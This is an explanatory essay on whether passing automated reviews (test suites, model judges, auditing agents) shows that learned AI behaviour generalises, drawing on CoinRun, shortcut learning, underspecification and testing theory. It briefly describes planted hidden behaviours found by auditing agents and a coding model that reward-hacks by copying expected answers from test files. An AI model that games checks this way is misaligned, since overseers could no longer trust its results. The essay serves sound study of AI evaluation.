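# Whether Passing an Automated Review Can Certify That Learned Behaviour Generalises

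## What would an automated review be certifying?

In an automated review, a program examines an AI system, or something the system has produced, and returns a pass or a fail. Developers rely on these reviews because a modern system produces far more material than people could read. Most of the systems under review are built by machine learning, so nobody wrote down the rule that turns their inputs into outputs. A training procedure adjusted a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs scored well on a set of examples. The learned behaviour is whatever rule the weights now implement, and the intended rule is the one the designers wanted over all the inputs that matter.

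A pass means that the reviewer found no fault in the finite number of cases it examined. The people who act on a pass usually care about other cases, such as the inputs users will send next month. They therefore need to know whether the behaviour generalises, that is, whether it stays fine on cases the reviewer did not examine.

### Reviewers and what they examine

The oldest kind of automated reviewer is the test suite, a fixed collection of inputs with a check on each output. A suite for a sorting program runs it on lists and compares the results with correctly sorted ones, without examining how the program produced its output.

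A language-model judge is a language model that grades another system's work against written instructions. Developers use judges for work that has no single right answer, such as an essay or a customer-service conversation. They can also give the judge a full transcript, which includes the system's intermediate reasoning, every command it issued, and its final answer.

An auditing agent is a language model with tools that chooses each check based on the results of the last one. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted hidden behaviours, which the agent has to find by questioning the model over many turns. Some of the agent's tools are prompting techniques that need only the model's outputs. Others read the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Evidence from weights or activations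 is called white-box evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting neural networks, notes that auditing agents can also work from behaviour alone.

The object under review also varies. It may be the trained system itself or something a trained system made, typically a program. In reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), the trained system is called a policy, meaning a rule that determines what the system does next from what it observes. The same reasoning applies to both kinds of object, and it is easiest to see with a program.

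Suppose a coding model writes a function that identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by four. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900 and 2100. It is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, so a test suite that draws only from that range will pass it, even if the suite tests all 199 years. Everything in the suite's report will be true even though the function is wrong.

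A programmer could catch this mistake by reading the function, but nobody can read a policy from its weights that way. A pass also covers only the function reviewed. The model that wrote it may write the next one differently, so a claim about the model requires a sample of its programs, which leaves other programs unexamined just as a review of one function can leave cases unexamined.

### New cases of the same kind, and new kinds of case

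In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple video game, CoinRun, to measure whether agents can handle levels they have not met before. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward. A generator builds each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

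The researchers trained agents on fixed sets of levels and then tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. When trained on 100 levels, the stronger of their two standard network designs solved 99% of those levels and 67% of the new ones. When trained on 16,000, it solved about 98% of both. The agent trained on 16,000 levels generalises to new cases of the same kind, since its training and test levels come from one distribution, meaning the same range of cases occurs with the same frequencies. The agent trained on 100 levels had largely memorised them, which a reviewer with new levels would detect.

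Generalisation under distribution shift is a stricter requirement. The reviewed distribution is the distribution of cases a reviewer draws, and the deployment distribution is the distribution of cases the system meets in use. A shift is any difference between the two. Let *D* be the set of cases on which the learned rule and the intended rule give different results. A review estimates how often cases from the reviewed distribution fall in *D*, but its users need to know how often deployment cases do. If the reviewed distribution assigns *D* zero probability, a system can pass a flawless review and still fail at any rate in deployment, up to 100%.

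Learned rules often pass tests that resemble their training data and fail when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing once the researchers controlled for position. It had learned the objects' positions and nothing useful about their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that tests on pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules, no matter how many pictures are used.

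A shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all or nearly all of the training cases but departs from it elsewhere. Checking whether a year is divisible by four is a shortcut for identifying leap years. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could do reasonably well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

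### The coin and the right-hand wall

In the original CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and getting to the end require the same behaviour. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used the game to test for shortcuts in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then ran it on new levels where the coin lay at a random, reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles and travelled competently to the end, but it generally ignored the coin, though it sometimes ran into it by accident.

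They distinguished two kinds of failure. In some levels the agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of capability. In others it missed the coin and continued to the end, still competent but pursuing the wrong goal. They compared it with a baseline agent that could not see the coin and so could pick it up only by chance. Even the agent trained without any displaced coins ran past the coin less often than this baseline did.

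Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline in *CoinRun*, a paper that promotes a proprietary remedy. Their trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a crude script that always moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. They attribute the small gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. This is plausible, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins even if the coins don't attract it.

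Koch and colleagues examined the critic, the part of such an agent that estimates future reward during training, on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, whereas being at the end of the level raised it considerably. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a helper program to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. Given the raw image, the helper called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given the agent's internal features, it called the expert more often when the coin was absent, which suggests that those features do not represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, but the safest reading is that the coin had little influence on the agent, and perhaps none.

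Even "get to the end" does not accurately describe what the agent learned. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. So at least three rules (take the coin, reach the wall, move right) fit the training levels. The agent's actions matched moving right and the critic's estimates matched reaching the wall, but neither was the intended rule of taking the coin.

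In this game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved behaviour on the displaced-coin levels. That figure does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that could distinguish the true goal from a proxy in three small maze games. Ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 1% of the training levels in one game and about 10% in the other two. In a review, the counterpart of such a level is a discriminating check, one on which the intended rule and a named shortcut give different answers.

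### Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking

The standard term for the CoinRun failure is now goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to a system that competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations despite having received correct feedback in training, but not to one that merely breaks or acts at random. Language models can fail this way too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for each missing value before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

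Behaviour outside training also tends to be orderly, even though the training reward does not constrain it there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch particular coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So it makes sense to ask which rule an agent has learned, and to expect the answer to cover more than the training cases.

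Reward hacking is a different fault. It means scoring well on the measure used for training or grading without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it in terms of rewards, as doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true one. A coding model that looks up the expected answers in a test file and prints them is hacking its reward. The CoinRun agent is not, because its reward was correct and it scores badly by that reward on levels where the coin has been moved. One system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes.

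The score will reveal goal misgeneralisation if the reviewer's sample includes the right cases. But reward hacking can go undetected whatever cases the reviewer chooses if the review uses the same faulty measure as training. The measure then needs fixing.

### A thousand fresh levels

Evidence is any observation that should make a claim more or less probable. A certificate goes further by stating that a property holds over a specified range of cases, along with the assumptions and the chance of error. A pass is always an observation, but how the reviewer chose its cases determines what the pass is evidence for and what certificate it could support.

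A hypothetical reviewer runs the CoinRun agent on 1,000 new levels from the original generator, which always puts the coin at the right-hand end, and counts a success rate below 95% as a fault. Real reviewers make mistakes at rates that researchers have measured, but this one makes none. The agent collects the coin in 980 levels, so the reviewer passes it. That success rate matches the 98% that Cobbe and colleagues recorded for their best agents on an earlier build of the game.

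That pass shows that the agent did not memorise its training levels and can cope with unfamiliar arrangements of pits and monsters. Its success rate on the generator's levels is very probably close to 98%. The result would support a certificate that the agent collects the coin at least 97% of the time on levels from this generator, assuming that the 1,000 levels were independent random draws and that nobody has altered the agent since. The chance of error is below one in twenty, because an agent with a true rate under 97% would collect the coin on 980 or more of the 1,000 levels less often than that.

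The pass gives no reason at all to think that the agent goes for the coin. If it does, 980 successes are about what one would expect. If it only runs to the right, 980 successes are exactly as probable, because in every one of those levels running to the right led to the coin. Whatever odds a reader gave to the two rules beforehand, the odds afterwards should be the same. A million levels from the same generator would not move them either. (That some rival rule survives any finite set of checks is a general result, but here the surviving rival is one that training actually produced.)

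More access alone would not help the reviewer much. Full recordings of the 1,000 levels show a character running right and taking a coin, which fits both rules. Even the test on the critic required comparing images with and without a coin, so somebody had to think of varying the coin first.

Moving the coin helps, but less than one might expect if the reviewer only counts the coins collected. The standard agent in Armstrong and colleagues still picked up 59% of displaced coins because many of them lay on its way, and those levels can't distinguish it from an agent that seeks the coin. Their own agent, which turns back for the coin, managed 72%. Telling 59% from 72% with reasonable confidence takes about a hundred levels. A recording can settle the matter much faster. Armstrong and colleagues print a frame in which the standard agent is stuck at the right-hand wall, jumping, with the coin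 visible behind it.

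## Why can no finite set of checks prove which rule was learned?

The CoinRun agent's 980 successes were consistent with both taking the coin and running to the right. Better-chosen levels would distinguish those two rules, but a general argument shows that other rules will still fit the results of any review that doesn't check every input.

1. A review checks finitely many inputs and leaves unchecked at least one input that matters.
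2. The reviewer's verdict depends only on the system's outputs for the checked inputs.
3. For every rule that passes, some other rule gives the same outputs on all the checked inputs and a different output on an unchecked one.
4. Therefore the reviewer would pass a system that had learned either rule, and the pass cannot prove which of them the system learned.

Almost any system worth reviewing has more inputs than a reviewer can check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible 20-word prompts. Premise 2 limits the argument to reviewers that judge by behaviour alone, which excludes reviewers that also read the system's activations.

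Premise 3 needs a proof, and the proof is a recipe for building the rival. Let *f* be any rule that passes, and let *u* be an input that the reviewer did not check. Define a second rule *g* as follows:

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x* other than *u*, and *g*(*u*) = any output other than *f*(*u*).

Since *u* is not among the checked inputs, *g* gives the same answers as *f* on all of them and passes too. The recipe works whenever the system has at least two possible outputs. A programmer could turn *f* into *g* by adding one "if" statement.

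### Counting the survivors

When there are few possible inputs, we can count the rules that remain possible after a set of checks. Suppose a system reads application forms with ten yes/no questions and answers "approve" or "refuse". There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible forms. A rule assigns one of two answers to each form, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. Each check of a new form eliminates half of the remaining rules. After 900 checks, 124 forms remain unchecked, and 2^124 rules, roughly 2 × 10^37, still agree with every check. Only one of them is the intended rule. Two rules remain after 1,023 checks, and the last check eliminates one of them. An exhaustive review therefore does prove which rule the system follows, at least if the system always gives the same answer to the same form.

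Most of those 2^124 rules are patternless lists of answers, but rival rules can also be simple. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) print two small programs that each look at four yes/no conditions and decide whether to act. One acts when the first and third conditions match, the other when the second and fourth match. The two programs agree on a test set of eight of the 16 possible inputs, but working through the other eight shows that they disagree on every one.

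The test set exposes every faulty variant of the first program made by changing a single "don't care" entry in its table to "yes" or "no". A reviewer could therefore check half of all possible inputs, catch every such fault, and still pass a rule that is as simple as the intended one but wrong on every remaining input.

### Green, grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary predictions in 1954, calling it "the new riddle of induction". (Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.) Chart's *The New Riddle of Induction* (1997) gives Goodman's original definition with an updated date. A thing is "grue" if it is green and was first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and was not observed before then. Every emerald seen by the end of 1999 was green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are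 grue" fitted those observations equally well, but the first implied that the first emerald dug up in 2000 would be green, and the second that it would be blue.

Chart warns against a common variant of the definition, "green before 2000, blue afterwards", because some solutions work only for that variant. Under the original definition, no emerald ever changes colour. The two hypotheses differ only about stones that nobody has yet looked at, and *f* and *g* differ in the same way.

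Goodman argued that whether a colour word mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, in reply to the objection that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. Cohnitz and Rossberg (2024), in an encyclopedia entry on Goodman, conclude that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which one may extend from past cases to new ones, from non-projectible predicates, which one may not. The observations don't supply that distinction.

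Goodman proposed that people may extend a description to new cases if it has a long record of use in predictions. He called this entrenchment, and "green" has such a record while "grue" has none. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that the proposal has had surprisingly little attention. It is little help with a trained network, because the history of a word in human speech is weak evidence about which features the network learned. The riddle arises both in training, where the network has to get from its examples to some rule, and in review, where somebody has to infer from the network's outputs which rule it learned. A description that seems natural to the reviewer may play no part in the network.

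In his 1982 reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt. Suppose a person who has only added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer by the person's earlier meaning is 5. Every earlier sum fits both operations. The sceptic then claims that no fact at all, about past answers or past thoughts, makes it true that the person meant plus.

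That stronger claim doesn't apply to what a network has learned, if "rule" just means the mapping from inputs to outputs. The weights fix that mapping, including on inputs nobody has tried, so there is a fact about which rule was learned, even if nobody knows it. The claim is more plausible for the rule the designers intended. They have considered only finitely many cases, and for some unforeseen input there may be no settled answer to what they wanted. In that case, a reviewer who tested the input could not mark the output right or wrong.

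### What program testers proved

Software engineers face this problem when they test programs. Zhu, Hall and May open their survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Even tests that run every part of the code can miss a bug. *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs* (Morell and Hamlet, 1981) gives the example of a program that should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. If *a* is greater than *b*, it correctly returns *a*, but otherwise it returns −*a* instead of *b*. Testing it on the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) runs every statement and every path, and it correctly returns 1 both times, but given (2, 5) it returns −2 instead of 5.

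Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) reached a more hopeful result in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proving that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem is about the criterion a tester uses to select test sets. The criterion is reliable if a program that passes one set that meets it would pass every such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one such set would reveal it. If a criterion has both properties and a program passes one set that meets it, the program would pass them all. The program therefore has no errors, because any error would make it fail at least one of those sets.

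It is hard to know that a criterion is both reliable and valid. For the faulty leap-year function, the criterion "any selection of years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable because the function passes every such selection, but it isn't valid because no selection includes a year the function gets wrong, such as 1900 or 2100.

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. A program that passes a reliable set is therefore correct. Howden proved that no mechanical procedure can generate a reliable set of tests for every program.

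Every program has a finite reliable test set. If the program is wrong somewhere, a single input on which it errs is enough, and if it is right everywhere, any set will do because there is no error to miss. But choosing a set this way requires already knowing whether the program is correct.

The halting problem shows why no procedure can determine in general which rule was learned. By a classic theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Take any program *M* and write a second program *P* that, given a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose *P* is meant to always return 0. Then *P* is correct exactly when *M* never stops.

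Suppose that some procedure could produce a finite reliable test set for any program. We could apply it to *P* and run *P* on every number in the set. If *P* returns only zeros, it is correct and *M* never stops. If it returns a 1 anywhere, *M* stops. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Morell and Hamlet also trace the limits of testing to this impossibility, and add that no general procedure can tell whether a given test set is reliable.

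Howden's theorem is stronger than the argument from unchecked inputs because it rules out even a procedure that can read the program's code as well as run it, but it applies less widely. A neural network with a fixed maximum input size and fixed numerical precision has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes its calculation, so an exhaustive test set exists and a simple procedure could list it. The obstacle there is the number of prompts, 10^94. The theorem bears more directly on the programs that a coding model writes, because those programs can loop without limit.

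In a 1982 analysis, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin distinguished two meanings of "sufficient tests", which Bergadano and Gunetti state as definitions in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. The first assumes a correct program for comparison. Tests are reliable if agreement with that program on the tests implies agreement on every input. The second requires only a set of alternative programs, at least one of them correct, even if nobody knows which. Tests are adequate if they distinguish the program under test from every alternative that behaves differently on at least one input. A program that gives correct outputs on adequate tests must be correct, because it agrees with the correct alternative on those tests, and the tests would have revealed any difference between the two.

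Budd and colleagues prove that generating adequate tests automatically is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they behave identically on every input. Given adequate tests for a program, anyone could decide whether it is equivalent to a given alternative by running both on the tests and comparing the results. No procedure can decide equivalence for most programming languages of interest, so if the alternatives include every program in the language, no procedure can generate adequate tests for every program. The solution is to narrow the alternatives beforehand, as Chow does in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* by considering only control structures with a fixed, finite number of states.

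Bergadano and Gunetti also connect testing with learning. In their account, tests are adequate for a program exactly when a learner who knew the set of alternatives and saw the program's outputs on those tests could identify its behaviour with certainty. So if a learner could adopt either of two rules from a set of levels, as with CoinRun's original levels, a reviewer can't tell from those levels which rule it adopted.

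### From a possible rival to a probable or harmful one

The construction of *g* proves that a rival rule exists. It does not show that the system has probably learned a rival, or that a rival would cause any trouble in use, though people often infer these claims from the first.

The probability of a rival rule depends on how the system acquired its own. Suppose somebody considers all 2^1,024 rules for the application forms equally probable at the start. After 900 correct answers, half of the surviving rules approve any given unchecked form and half refuse it, so the 900 successes are no guide to the 901st form. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, because hardly anyone believes that training is equally likely to produce every rule. But the belief that training favours the intended rule over its rivals is a claim about training, and it needs its own evidence. An engineer who dismisses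 *g* as contrived is making such a claim, and so is a critic who concludes that the system probably follows *g* because no test can rule it out.

Whether a rival rule matters depends on which inputs arrive in use and how much harm an error would do. A rule that is wrong about one form in 1,024 does no harm if nobody submits that form, but a great deal if a third of applicants do. The faulty leap-year function is certainly the wrong rule, but it would work for decades in a program that handles only current dates. A fairly unlikely rival may still deserve attention if its one bad output could not be undone.

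### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that the same argument applies to driving tests, drug trials and every scientific law. A driving examiner watches a candidate for well under an hour on a few local roads, so a candidate who stops at red lights on those roads and ignores them everywhere else would pass. A drug trial cannot include next year's patients, and a scientific law also rests on a limited number of observations. According to this objection, if the argument is no reason to distrust driving licences, it is no reason to distrust an automated review.

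The objection is correct that underdetermination isn't peculiar to neural networks, and anyone who concludes from it that a pass is worthless would have to say the same of the driving test. But the objection doesn't show that all inductions are equally good. A lecture handout, *The new riddle of induction* (2016), notes that Goodman took the difference between good and bad inductive inferences much more seriously than David Hume had. People trust the driving test because they think a short drive is a good basis for predicting how someone will drive for years afterwards, and their reasons for thinking so come mostly from outside the test.

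Driving examiners have good reason to think the strange rival rules improbable before the test begins. They know what mistakes learners make, having been learners themselves and having taught and watched many others. Nobody has met a learner who learned to stop at red lights only on particular streets. Candidates also want to stay alive, and there is a long record of how drivers behave once they are licensed. A short test therefore only has to check for ordinary faults, such as poor clutch control or not checking the mirrors.

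People have less of this knowledge about trained networks, and some of what they do know suggests that networks may learn different rules from people. The network in Geirhos and colleagues told stars from moons by their position in the picture. Few people would do that, so an examiner used to people would not think to check for it. A test that gives good evidence about a person can therefore give poor evidence about a network, even if their answers are identical.

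This reply shows a relevant difference between testing networks and testing drivers, but it has limits. Knowledge of human learners is also incomplete, since a candidate can drive carefully beside an examiner and recklessly a week later. Ignorance about networks makes it uncertain how probable a rival rule is, but doesn't show that one is probable. Researchers can also reduce this ignorance by studying which rules a given training method tends to produce and applying the results to similar systems, with less confidence the more a new system differs from those they studied.

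In the closely parallel case of program testing, Budd and colleagues get around the general impossibility by assuming the competent programmer hypothesis, which says that whoever wrote the program understood the task, so the program is either correct or close to a correct one. Tests then need to exclude only the nearby alternatives. This assumption rests on background knowledge about human authors. A coding model that learned from human programs may often satisfy it, and its bugs may then look like a person's. But a model that has learned to look up the expected answers and print them produces programs that are nowhere near a correct one, and there is no particular reason to expect a test suite built to catch small mistakes to catch those.

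## Does training itself favour the intended rule?

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step, and this process reaches some of the rules that fit the training examples much more easily than others. If the intended rule is usually one of the easy ones, then most of the rival rules that no finite review can exclude were unlikely to be learned in the first place, and passing the review could be strong evidence that the network learned the intended rule.

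### Simplicity bias

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how much more likely a network with random weights is to produce some rules than others. Their network had seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible rules, almost all of which the network can express. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and recorded which rule each setting produced. Some rules came up many times, whereas almost certainly none would have repeated if all the rules were equally probable. They estimate that the probabilities of different rules span 39 orders of magnitude.

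The probable rules were all simple. To measure complexity, the researchers wrote a rule's 128 answers in a row and calculated how far a compression method could shorten the row. A row of zeros shrinks to almost nothing, while a patternless row hardly shrinks at all. The results fit a theoretical limit:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce the rule *f*, *K*(*f*) is the rule's complexity in bits, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on the rule. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

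Valle Pérez and colleagues studied random weights rather than trained ones, so they had to assume that training chooses roughly evenly among the weight settings that fit every example. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite a later comparison that supports this assumption to a first approximation. They also tested how the bias affects learning, using a network whose bias weakens as the spread of its initial weights increases. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. When the target rule was simple, networks with a weaker bias made significantly more mistakes on the unseen inputs. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the 2^64 rules that fit, did no better than chance, as with the application forms. When the target rule was very complex, every learner did badly.

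Simplicity bias therefore answers part of the underdetermination argument. Suppose, as an idealisation, that each extra bit of complexity halves a rule's probability. The contrived rival *g* is the rule *f* with an exception at a single prompt, and picking out one prompt from 10^94 takes about 312 bits, so any particular *g* is about 10^94 times less probable than *f*. But there are also about 10^94 such rivals, so the chance that a network follows one of them is roughly as high as the chance that it follows *f* exactly. Mingard and colleagues similarly found that, in their strongly biased network before training, the number of rules grew with complexity about as fast as the probability of each one fell, so the network was about as likely to have a complex rule as a simple one. A reviewer can therefore dismiss an exception at a named prompt, but not the possibility of an exception somewhere.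 That possibility matters less than it may seem, because one bad prompt in 10^94 will hardly ever turn up by chance.

### When the shortcut is the simpler rule

The rival rules that matter are wrong about many inputs, and they are often simpler than the intended rule. "Divisible by four" is the leap-year rule without its exceptions for century years. Always moving right is simpler than going to a coin, because the agent does not need to recognise the coin. Even in Mingard and colleagues' small network, the strongly biased version most often learned a rule simpler than the target.

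Let *s* be a shortcut and *f* the intended rule. As with the two rules that fitted the original CoinRun levels, a training set *S* that is consistent with both leaves the odds between them where they started:

*P*(*s* | *S*) / *P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*s*) / *P*(*f*)

The bias that makes *g* improbable also favours a shortcut *s* that is simpler than the intended rule. Under the same idealisation, if *s* is ten bits simpler, it is about 1,000 times as probable.

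It is hard to say in advance which of two rules will be simpler for a large network to learn. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity, which broadly agreed but not completely, and left open which one best captures regularities in the real world. The strength of the bias towards simplicity also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces much of the bias to activation functions, the formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs. Researchers chose these functions by trial and error, largely on vision tasks. According to the paper, the bias is very effective on average, but an average over tasks gives a reviewer little assurance about one particular system.

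Today's language models are mostly transformers, a network design that also has this bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) collects the evidence, including a finding that large pretrained models tend to rely on shortcuts in simple reasoning tasks. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes how the bias kept transformers from learning the true function when the inputs were noisy. Most runs ended at similar accuracies, but a few got significantly closer to the true function by luck.

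### One hundred BERTs

To test whether luck can decide which rule a network learns, researchers can train the same network repeatedly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a particular task) 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained copy, which had already learned from a large body of text. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the examples.

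The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a sentence that reuses another's words usually follows from it, so answering yes when the words overlap is a workable shortcut. A diagnostic test called HANS includes pairs on which that shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

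| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All pairs on which word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

People usually cite the experiment because runs that scored within about one point of each other on the ordinary test differed by up to 72 points on one kind of diagnostic pair. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which the better and worse runs lay in separate regions of the space of possible weights. This suggests that the runs reached two distinct kinds of solution rather than noisy versions of the same one.

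The means matter at least as much to a reviewer. A typical run got only 28% of the misleading pairs right, well below guessing, so the shortcut was the usual outcome. On the passive sentences, the 100 runs hardly differed because nearly all of them were nearly always wrong. A reviewer who took agreement between retrained models as a sign that they had learned the intended rule would have been most confident about these sentences.

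### Underspecification

A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (new cases from the training distribution). They reason that if misleading data alone caused failures in use, identically trained models should all have the same defects. So they retrained models with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and compared them on stress tests, whose inputs are designed to probe for a particular weakness.

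In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, using a different random seed for each. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on ordinary images. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not detectably predict accuracy on the corrupted ones. But most of the fall from 76% to 20% was common to all 50 copies, and the seed made only a modest difference. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

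Another case study measured how much models relied on gender stereotypes about professions when working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The researchers pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on this task. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which one candidate was identified by profession and the other words were enough to settle the answer. For each profession, they calculated how far switching the pronoun between male and female changed the model's answer, and correlated this with the percentage of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. It had almost no relation to ordinary accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero), so a model did not need to rely strongly on the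 gender shortcut to be accurate. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so some of the variation came from pretraining.

Some differences between runs are measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the standard BERT model 1,000 times on a paraphrase task and found a standard deviation of 0.80 points in test error, but estimated that it would be 0.21 with unlimited test cases. Noise on that scale cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%. It could explain some smaller gaps, so D'Amour and colleagues checked several of their results against what random errors would produce. In a skin-condition classifier, for example, the variation looked systematic for one skin type but was consistent with sampling noise for three others.

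Retraining finds only the rules that chance produces. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for alternatives deliberately. They trained several image models together and computed each model's input gradient, which measures how the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. They penalised similarity between any two models' gradients so that the models would rely on different features. They also penalised sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural images, because models that differed only in that sensitivity would give the same answers on every real photograph. When they applied the method to questions about photographs, three models gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the pictures.

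Because the method forces the models to differ, its results are evidence of which rules fit the data, not of how often ordinary training would find them. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without an added assumption or further information. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses a simple form of such information, a written description of the task, which can distinguish the intended rule from a misleading one when the labelled examples do not.

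### Have larger models narrowed the spread?

BERT and ResNet-50 are old and small by current standards, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). They describe training as largely stable. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was consistent across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size.

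The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, two runs with that kappa would give the same answer about five times in eight. Models this small often guess, so some of the disagreement may not reflect different rules. The result qualifies the earlier finding of instability but doesn't contradict it. D'Amour and colleagues also found stable scores on ordinary tests, and the variation they reported was on stress tests, which the newer study mostly did not use.

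*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that runs from five of the same seeds assign to the next token (a word or part of a word). Early in training the runs grew more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. They then moved apart when they began to use context, even though every run was still improving. The larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, runs ended further apart than they began. Scale therefore seems to reduce the differences between runs, but mostly where there is plenty of training data, and the cases that concern a reviewer tend to be rare.

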